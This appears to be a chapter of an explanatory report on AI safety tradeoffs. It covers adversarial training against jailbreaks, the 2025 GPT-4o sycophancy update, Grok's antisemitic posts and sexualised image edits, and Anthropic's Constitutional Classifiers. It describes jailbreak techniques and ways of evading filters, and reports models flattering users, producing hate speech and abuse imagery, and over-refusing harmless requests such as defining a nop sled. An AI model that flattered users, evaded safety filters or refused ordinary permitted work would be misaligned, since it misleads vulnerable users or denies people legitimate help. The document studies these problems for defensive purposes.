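With a chat model, developers usually train the model that writes the answers, so a mistake in training affects the answers. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one language model to attack another, Llama-3.1-8B, by rewriting harmful requests. The attacker's reward was the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed answer and one for keeping the original harmful purpose, so a rewrite that succeeded only because it had become harmless received no reward.

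The researchers collected about 800 rewrites that worked and trained the defending model on them, together with about 800 undisguised harmful requests. In the first stage, they rewarded refusals, gave a larger reward to refusals that included an explanation, and gave none for compliance. This raised the model's refusal rate on the successful rewrites from 0% to 48%. They then sampled many answers to each rewrite, kept the best refusals, and trained the model to imitate them. At this stage they mixed in ordinary instructions with helpful answers so the model would not learn to refuse everything.

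The average harm score, which measures how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, fell by 43.2% across five kinds of attack not used in training. For an attack that adjusted its wording after each refusal, the score fell by only 20% to 28%. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages became slightly more effective on one of the two test sets.

The hardened model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a widely used collection, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations over several turns, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. That loss was concentrated in fiction and role-play, as were the model's extra refusals of harmless prompts that sound risky. The attacking model had learned on its own to disguise harmful requests with fictional settings, so the hardened model had learned to treat fiction as a warning sign, although novelists and game players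 use it for harmless purposes.

Zero refusals in 100 prompts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that wrongly refused 3% of ordinary instructions would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 100. At that rate, it would wrongly block 3 million of the 100 million conversations in the earlier example.

A developer can also skip the wording of attacks and train against changes inside the model. Activations are the numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. If *f* now stands for the first part of the model, which turns text into activations, and *g* for the rest, which turns activations into an answer, the two methods differ in where the attack takes place:

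- Attack on the input: *g*(*f*(*x* + δ))
- Attack on the activations: *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)

The second approach is latent adversarial training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version that works as follows:

1. The training program gives the model a harmful request and records its activations.
2. It searches for a small change to those activations that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. A fixed limit on the size of the change keeps the search close to the original activations.
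3. It leaves the change in place and adjusts the model's parameters to make a safe answer more likely.
4. It also trains the model on harmless requests, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

Searching over activations is usually much faster than searching over words, because the program can calculate which way to move each number. It can also find weaknesses that nobody has yet written a prompt to exploit. But some of the altered activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, and a model that learns to refuse in all of them may become more cautious than real attacks require.

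### One model, five training methods

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared latent adversarial training with four alternatives on several models. They used six kinds of jailbreak to measure resistance, and two sets of harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. One set came from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the other from Alpaca. These are their results for Llama-2-7B:

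| Training method | Average attack success | Answers XSTest prompts | Answers Alpaca prompts | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.2% | 72% | 99.3% | 6.0 |
| Augmented refusal training | 2.2% | 30% | 96.6% | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training on word embeddings | 8.8% | 20% | 95.9% | 5.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 1.3% | 10% | 86.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.9% | 60% | 95.8% | 5.2 |
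| Fail-closed alignment | 1.0% | 46% | 97.4% | 5.5 |

Latent adversarial training stopped most of the attacks, but the model then refused nine in ten of the harmless XSTest prompts. It also refused about one in eight ordinary instructions, which matters more for a general service because ordinary instructions are far more common. Two other methods achieved similar resistance while letting the model answer many more XSTest prompts. DeepRefusal answered six times as many, and fail-closed alignment, Coalson and Hong's own method, answered nearly five times as many. The remaining two methods cut XSTest compliance to 30% or less, and the one that trains on word embeddings, the numbers that represent words as they enter the model, also stopped fewer attacks.

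The break-even harm depends heavily on the training method. The earlier example assumed 100 million conversations, 100 serious attackers, $1 per wrongful block and uplift of 10 percentage points. If *f* is the drop in Alpaca compliance and *s* is the fall in attack success, latent adversarial training costs $12.5 million and prevents 1.29 attacks, so it breaks even if each attack does $9.7 million of harm. Fail-closed alignment costs $1.9 million and prevents 1.32 attacks, so it breaks even at $1.4 million per attack. A developer who tested only latent adversarial training might conclude that resistance was too expensive.

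In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the model's internal numbers. Jailbreaks often work by weakening that pattern. DeepRefusal removes it at random points during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Coalson and Hong's method, fail-closed alignment, finds one such direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the direction the model has learned to use instead, blocks both, and repeats this for ten rounds. In a version of Llama-3-8B trained this way, blocking all ten directions raised attack success on plain harmful requests to only 1%. When each round of training blocked only the latest direction, removing all ten afterward raised attack success to 97%.

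The method also includes a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. The researchers varied the weight of this penalty on another model, Gemma-2-2B. With no penalty, average attack success was 0.1%, but the model answered only 40.8% of harmless test prompts. With the heaviest penalty, attack success was 1.8% and the model answered 94.5%. A developer who dropped the penalty to reduce attack success by 1.7 points would lose more than half of the harmless answers.

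Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and often refused harmless prompts even before the extra training, so its figures are a poor guide to current models. On the newer Qwen2.5-14B, latent adversarial training cut attack success from 28.5% to 0.6%, while compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell only from 94% to 86%. Fail-closed alignment reduced attack success to 1.1% with almost no measured loss of usefulness. Model age does not explain everything, though, because latent adversarial training lowered XSTest compliance from 98% to 60% on Llama-3-8B, which is also newer than Llama-2-7B.

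The comparison probably makes fail-closed alignment look somewhat better than it is. Its training data included 200 XSTest prompts, similar to but different from those in the test. The test used only 50 XSTest prompts, so the gap between 60% and 46% in the table is seven prompts. Across all five models, the difference in attack success between fail-closed alignment (1.6%) and latent adversarial training (2.1%) was too small to be statistically clear. The difference in usefulness was larger. Models trained with fail-closed alignment complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

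Fixed tests also overstate resistance to attackers who adapt, and even an unchanged attack can become far more effective in a new setting. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% when the researchers gave the model an ordinary personality in its system prompt.

### Paying for resistance and not getting it

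*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences on seven models, including GPT-4. It measured accuracy on 570 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, resistance to six kinds of jailbreak, and refusals of 500 prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. In one example, a defended Llama model refused to define "nop sled", a basic computer security term that the undefended model had defined correctly.

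The largest loss of accuracy came from changing prompts rather than from training. One defence that adds protective text to each prompt reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2%. The same defence raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77% to 80% and lowered its refusals of the harmless-sounding prompts from 9% to 6%. GPT-4 wrote longer reasoning with the added text, which may have helped it answer correctly.

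Extra training mostly preserved accuracy but greatly increased refusals:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Refusals before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 18% → 50% | 7% → 42% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48% → 49% | 11% → 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% → 62% | 19% → 95% |

Mistral's accuracy rose because the training had taught it to follow the required format, not because it had become more knowledgeable. Mai and colleagues counted any answer that ignored the format as wrong. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would have missed most of the harm that training did to all three models.

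Mistral and Vicuna became much more resistant in return. The success rate of a role-play attack fell from 88% to 19% against Mistral and from 80% to 3% against Vicuna. Llama 3 did not benefit, since the attacks had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time on average before training and succeeded about 1 percentage point more often afterward. This makes *s* slightly negative for Llama 3 in the break-even rule, so no value of *H* could justify its extra refusals.

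The refusal figures may exaggerate the harm to users. Half of the 500 prompts were labelled "controversial" rather than "harmless", and some developers would want a model to decline a few of the controversial ones. All of the models are now old. Llama 3 was also trained with a different method from Mistral and Vicuna, so its poor result may reflect that method as much as its earlier safety training.

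### A proof that perfect resistance has a price

Experiments can show that one method of training resistance preserves more of a model's ordinary behaviour than another, but they cannot show that any method preserves all of it. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) proves mathematically that, under certain conditions, a model cannot both have perfect resistance and fully preserve its ordinary behaviour.

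They treat a prompt as a grid of numbers that an attacker can change gradually. Some changes affect how harmful the model takes the request to be. Others leave that interpretation alone but still push the model from refusing towards answering, and the researchers call these refusal-escape directions. They calculate one in two steps:

*R* = *P*(*J*\* *Y*)

*Y* is a direction in the model's final activations that separates answering from refusing. *J*\* maps *Y* back through the network to the change in the prompt that would move the activations most strongly along *Y*. *P* removes any part of that change that would alter the perceived harm. If *R* is not zero, an attacker can move the model towards answering without reducing the perceived harm of the request.

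A perfectly resistant model, in this sense, would have no escape directions around any harmful request. Chen and colleagues showed that some of these directions arise from parts of the network whose contributions training cannot simply switch off, such as the connections that carry information past each layer. The layers that do most of the model's processing would have to cancel those contributions, but they also produce its answers to harmless requests. According to the theorem, if exact cancellation near harmful requests requires one pattern of behaviour and preserving ordinary answers requires another, no setting of the parameters can achieve both.

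The proof assumes that the patterns are analytic functions, a particularly smooth kind, so the layers cannot follow one pattern for harmful requests and the other for harmless ones. If an analytic function equals *x*² everywhere between 0 and 1, it equals *x*² on the whole number line. Similarly, fixing the layers' behaviour exactly in a small region around harmful requests fixes it throughout the connected region that contains both kinds of request.

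Chen and colleagues did not prove that real models meet these conditions. They think the two patterns will generally differ, but they could not show this because good ordinary behaviour is too hard to specify. The proof also assumes that, for small changes to a prompt, only certain directions affect the model's estimate of how harmful the prompt is. A real model's interpretation may be more complicated.

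The requirement for exact cancellation is an even greater limitation. A polynomial can stay very close to *x*² between 0 and 1 and follow a different curve between 2 and 3. Likewise, a model might nearly eliminate its escape directions around harmful requests and still behave normally elsewhere. Chen and colleagues accept that reducing the directions below some useful level may be enough. Attackers in a chat service also have to use text, so the developer does not need to defend every point in a continuous space.

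Their experiments suggest that refusal-escape directions play a part in real jailbreaks. The researchers gradually transformed refused prompts into successful jailbreaks on five models, using five kinds of attack. In many cases the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the transformation, and the refusal-escape direction accounted for most of the change from refusing to answering. But the researchers did not train any model to remove these directions, so they did not measure the downsides of doing so.

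### Which costs a developer could avoid

Some loss of helpfulness seems unavoidable because harmful and harmless requests can be identical. Yang and colleagues' argument depends on a gap between classes, and there is no gap when a worried parent and a poisoner ask the same question about household chemicals. Any training method that makes the model refuse the poisoner will make it refuse the parent too.

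Fiction is less clear-cut. Attackers and novelists both ask for scenes about dangerous work, so a model that refuses the attackers will sometimes refuse the novelists too. But it could often write the scene without instructions that would work in real life. Better training examples may therefore prevent the part of the loss in *CHASE* that came from refusing harmless stories outright.

Refusals of clearly ordinary requests seem to come mostly from the training method. One kind of training lowered Llama-2-7B's compliance with Alpaca instructions by 12.5 points, while another that produced similar resistance lowered it by 1.9. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no link between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. They suggest that models with high over-refusal react to superficial signs of risk. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because the site would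 feature "debatable content".

Training a model to consider what an ambiguous request might mean can reduce this kind of error. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained models to think through unsafe interpretations without letting those interpretations decide the answer. The models refused fewer harmless requests than those trained with an earlier reasoning-based approach, and were more robust to attacks. The training improved both ordinary performance and robustness, much as dropout had for image classifiers.

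A developer should therefore compare several training methods before concluding that resistance requires a loss of usefulness. The comparison has to cover ordinary requests, harmless requests that sound risky, and the quality of longer conversations, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. It also has to use the developer's own model, because the training experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

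After eliminating the avoidable losses, the developer still has to decide how much resistance to train in. For Gemma-2-2B, removing the last 1.7 points of attack success meant losing more than half of the harmless answers. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for a model that handles only dangerous biology, but almost never for a general assistant. The developer of a general assistant could instead accept the small remaining risk or leave it to a filter outside the model.

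## Two models that users could steer too easily: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

Training can also make a model easier to manipulate, as in two 2025 failures that did not depend on a jailbreak. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model agree with users too readily. In July Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies, and Musk blamed the chatbot's eagerness to please users.

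### How OpenAI came to release the GPT-4o update

OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering the people who rate the answers instead of improving the answers. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which also covers the tests and the decision to release.

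In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

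An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* in the total score, and the primary signal has the rest, the two answers score

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w* = 0.8 − 0.2*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds 0.5. If *w* starts at zero, three changes that each add 0.2 all look safe when the developer tries them one at a time. Together they raise *w* to 0.6, so training starts to favour the flattering answer.

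Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user.

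OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' unease, and it chose to release the model, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

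Besides complimenting users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits Bloomberg with a case in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

### Why approval ratings reward a model that gives way

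Suppose 100 people ask whether the same weak business plan is sound. Sixty hope it is, 40 suspect it is not, and each gives a thumbs-up only to an answer that agrees with them. A model that tells everyone the plan is weak gets 40 thumbs-ups, one that praises the plan to everyone gets 60, and one that agrees with each person gets 100.

More generally, if *a*(*x*, *y*) is the approval that answer *y* to prompt *x* can expect, then

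highest possible average approval = average over *x* of [ max over *y* of *a*(*x*, *y*) ]

The developer gets the highest average rating when the model gives each user the answer that user likes best. Since the prompt often shows what the user hopes to hear, the best-rated model changes its verdict to match. Anyone can then get the verdict they want through how they phrase the question, even unintentionally.

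Real users are harder to please than the ones in this example. Many dislike flattery, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer at the time. It can't show whether the plan failed six months later, or whether constant agreement became harmful over many conversations. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

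Sycophantic answers can therefore raise a model's average rating, whereas jailbreaks are too rare to lower it noticeably. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 was in a state where agreement would be dangerous, that was 50,000 people a week. An A/B test on 20,000 users would include about two of them, and both might give the dangerous answer a thumbs-up, so a larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

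The break-even rule needs two adjustments for this kind of failure. On the right side, *A* has to include vulnerable users as well as attackers. Vulnerable users far outnumber attackers, though the harm to each is usually much smaller than the harm from a serious attack. If the sycophantic version did an average of $100 of harm to each of the 50,000, the total would be $5 million a week. On the left side, a developer who measures usefulness by approval will count the loss of flattery as a loss of usefulness, and will overestimate what resistance takes away from users.

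### Grok's users and xAI's instructions

Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI edited the chatbot's public system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before it answers. The new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Blames X’s Antisemitic AI Meltdown on Grok*, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", adding, "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially".

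xAI gave a different explanation later that week. In a statement that appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code change late on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. It identified three as the main culprits. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok echoed whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have declined or answered responsibly. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies.

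Users supplied some of the extremist material, and a few were probably provoking Grok on purpose. *Groks instructies* reproduces the full text of xAI's statement, in which the company says it disabled the replies "due to increased abusive usage". But according to the same statement, the bad replies also depended on xAI's own instructions. The company tried removing different parts of the prompt to find the lines responsible. After deleting the whole added set, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone.

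Provocation does not explain all the posts either. Engadget reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting. *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (Ha, 2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's claim that Grok was manipulated "easily falsified".

The underlying model probably mattered too, although xAI said the cause was independent of it. Willison's *Grok 4* (2025) reports software developer Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI's experiments varied the instructions but not the model, so they could not show whether a better-trained model would have resisted. X's first statement had said that users' reports helped the company see "where training could be improved".

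Outsiders had little chance of finding the weakness in advance, because the lines xAI blamed were not in the prompt it had published. Willison first suspected that prompt's lines about politically incorrect claims. Anyone who tested Grok with the published prompt would have been testing a different system. xAI says its checks before release include attacks by testers and trials against the range of personas found on X, but those checks either did not cover the code change or missed its effect.

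The accidental instructions also resembled ones that xAI used deliberately. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Musk's remark about compliance therefore only partly explains Grok's behavior. Grok did give way to users too easily, but xAI had told it to match their tone and had weakened its reasons to hold back.

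After the apology, xAI published a revised prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support, but instructed Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it. The prompt also allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. That makes Grok harder to steer, but somewhat less useful to a student who wants a one-sided speech for a debating club.

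The problem continued after the changes. In November 2025, Grok ranked Musk above other famous people at absurd and obscene feats. Musk again blamed users, saying "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the chatbot, according to PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best*.

### The image edits of January 2026

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X limited the tool to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it had blocked such edits of real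 people. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no provisional finding. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December.

X first blamed the users who wrote the prompts and announced no fix, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported. Many of those users were certainly responsible for what they asked for, but they did not have to manipulate Grok to get it. GAS(1) was already high, meaning that a single undisguised query would probably have succeeded. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over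 illegal hate content* (2026).

This looks much more like the result of permissive policy than of manipulation. Vergnolle argues that, for the sake of speed and edginess, the company removed safeguards or never built them, and cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

A stricter policy would have inconvenienced some legitimate users. KEYT reported that researchers at Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, found the trend may have started with adult performers who asked for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Grok could not reliably tell a performer's own photograph from a stranger's, so blocking these edits would have affected performers too. They could have used another tool or verified their identity. Sexualised images of children had no legitimate use to weigh against the harm.

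### Testing for manipulation without an attacker

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Under those rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

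Expert testers will sometimes be uneasy about a good update, and delaying it deprives hundreds of millions of people of an improvement. But delaying a personality change by a week does little harm, and the developer can use the time to find out what is bothering the testers. The case for waiting is weaker when an update fixes a serious fault.

A developer can measure sycophancy directly by asking a model the same question twice and changing only the user's stated opinion. If the model calls a contract fair when the user likes it and unfair when the user doesn't, the user's opinion has changed the verdict. Suppose this happens in 50 of 1,000 pairs with the old model and 300 with the new one. The new model is much easier to steer, even if its approval rating has gone up. The developer should also run the test over long conversations, since a model may keep its answer after the first objection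 but change it after the fifth.

The test should count changes in the model's judgement but not in its manner. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several personalities, and a user who asks for bluntness or encouragement should get it. A beginner and a lawyer may also need different explanations of the same contract, but neither should be able to change the model's assessment of whether the contract is fair merely by hoping for a particular answer.

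Identity checks and account bans help against attackers but do little about this kind of manipulation. The person steering the model may be a verified customer with no bad intentions, and is often the one who gets hurt.

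## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: resistance from outside the model

A developer can also use safety classifiers against people who try to extract dangerous knowledge. Anthropic first built its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they turned to classifiers partly because training a model on successful attacks did not protect it reliably. For example, resistance learned from attacks in ordinary text did not reliably carry over to computer code.

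A filter either passes an answer or stops it, so it can't make the answers it passes worse, whereas the training in *CHASE* made fiction and role-play worse. The filter's drawbacks are false positives, which the developer can count, and extra computation.

### From a written list to a working filter

The "constitution" here is a list of what the filters should block and what they should allow. It is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include making, purifying and spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed topics include household cleaners, cooking and school experiments. Anthropic turns the list into filters in five steps:

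1. A version of Claude without training to refuse writes questions on each topic, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Anthropic uses software to translate and paraphrase these examples and to rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It trains two language models on the results, along with harmless material from contractors. One learns to classify users' prompts, the other to classify answers.
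4. In use, the input classifier checks each prompt. As the guarded model writes, the output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the full answer is to be harmful.
5. If that estimate rises above a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

When the output classifier stops an answer partway through, the user keeps the text that has already appeared. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 of the stopped answers had already revealed harmful information.

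Adding examples from the list of allowed topics to the training data also improved the filters' resistance to attack by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, which lets more attacks through.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each conversation a score, and harmless conversations average 20 while attacks average 60. Both groups spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A better classifier gives attacks an average of 70 and leaves the harmless scores unchanged. With these invented figures, the results at three thresholds are:

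| Block scores above | Harmless conversations blocked, per million | Attacks caught, first classifier | Attacks caught, better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 233 | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 1,350 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 45 | 6,210 | 93.3% | 99.4% |

Lowering the first classifier's threshold from 55 to 45 raises its recall, the share of attacks it catches, from 69.1% to 93.3%, but also makes it block about 27 times as many harmless conversations. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. At a threshold of 50, the better classifier catches more attacks than the first does at 45 and blocks less than a quarter as many harmless conversations.

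Each further gain in recall costs more than the last. The earlier example had 100 million conversations, 100 serious attackers, a cost of $1 per wrongful block and uplift of 10 percentage points. If each attacker tries once, lowering the first classifier's threshold from 55 to 50 costs about $112,000 and prevents 1.5 attacks, so it breaks even at $75,000 of harm per attack. Lowering it again to 45 costs another $486,000 and prevents only 0.9 more attacks, so it breaks even at about $530,000. If an attack does $200,000 of harm, the developer should stop at 50.

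Sharma and colleagues instead set limits on false positives, then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, the limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points. Such limits keep a product usable, but they don't depend on how much harm an attack would do. A developer who applied the same limit to nerve agents and ordinary scams would probably block too little of the first or too much of the second.

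### A prototype that refused too much

The first version that Anthropic tested at length favoured resistance so heavily that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. If each refusal cost $1, that would come to $44 million per 100 million conversations.

The system did resist attack. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one. A successful jailbreak had to draw out answers to ten questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which met that standard for all ten questions. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading instead of the filters, by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by drawing out a very long answer that happened to contain the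 expected terms.

An improved version let through fewer attacks than the prototype on a sample of the participants' prompts, and it also refused less ordinary traffic, about 1.74%. However, the participants had no chance to adapt to the new version, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

The best-known results come from filters that Anthropic built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and narrowed to chemical weapons. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, they reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported in its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that this rise was not statistically significant.

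The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and this added cost belongs on the left side of the break-even rule. If a conversation costs one cent to run, the extra computation costs $237,000 per 100 million conversations. The wrongful blocks cost $380,000, so the extra computation is more than a third of the total.

### What the attackers achieved

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's method borderline universal.

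The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness in the filters. These differences make it hard to tell whether participants jailbroke the model because Anthropic had cut refusals so far below the prototype's 44%.

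Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks when Anthropic published the prototype's results, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. How much a partial jailbreak matters depends on how many steps the attacker has to get right. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a project that succeeds only if every step does:

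chance of finishing = (chance of completing each step)^*N*

The paper assumes that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. The most successful participant got full answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. The chance of finishing a 50-step project then falls from 7.7% with an unrestricted model to about one in 470,000.

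For a project with three steps, it falls only from 86% to 46%, so Willison's objection is much stronger there. The formula also assumes that an attacker gets only one try at each step. An attacker who notices a failure can ask again, which makes the protection for long projects much weaker than the formula implies.

### Screening everything cheaply and a little of it carefully

Anthropic's later tests exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. These disguises also made the model less capable, with two such attacks reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found the difference between the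 two reduced scores worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Red-team members found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the old pair of classifiers, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation.

To reduce that overhead, Cunningham and colleagues use two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Because an exchange wrongly flagged at the first stage gets a second check instead of a refusal, the developer can set the first classifier's threshold low.

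In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model computes anyway:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each activation in *a* by a learned weight in *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability of harm with the function σ. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the calculation would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, the researchers averaged the total over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not make an exchange look harmful.

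If the probe's score is high enough, the system runs a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts, pairing the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two external classifiers, whose errors overlapped more.

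Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's decisions without applying them to users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would have been blocked. But the second stage can't catch an attack the probe lets through. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93% of all attacks.

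Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if one method drew out detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons:

| Design | Computation (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
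| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. If a conversation costs one cent to serve, that overhead is $10,000 per 100 million conversations, down from $237,000.

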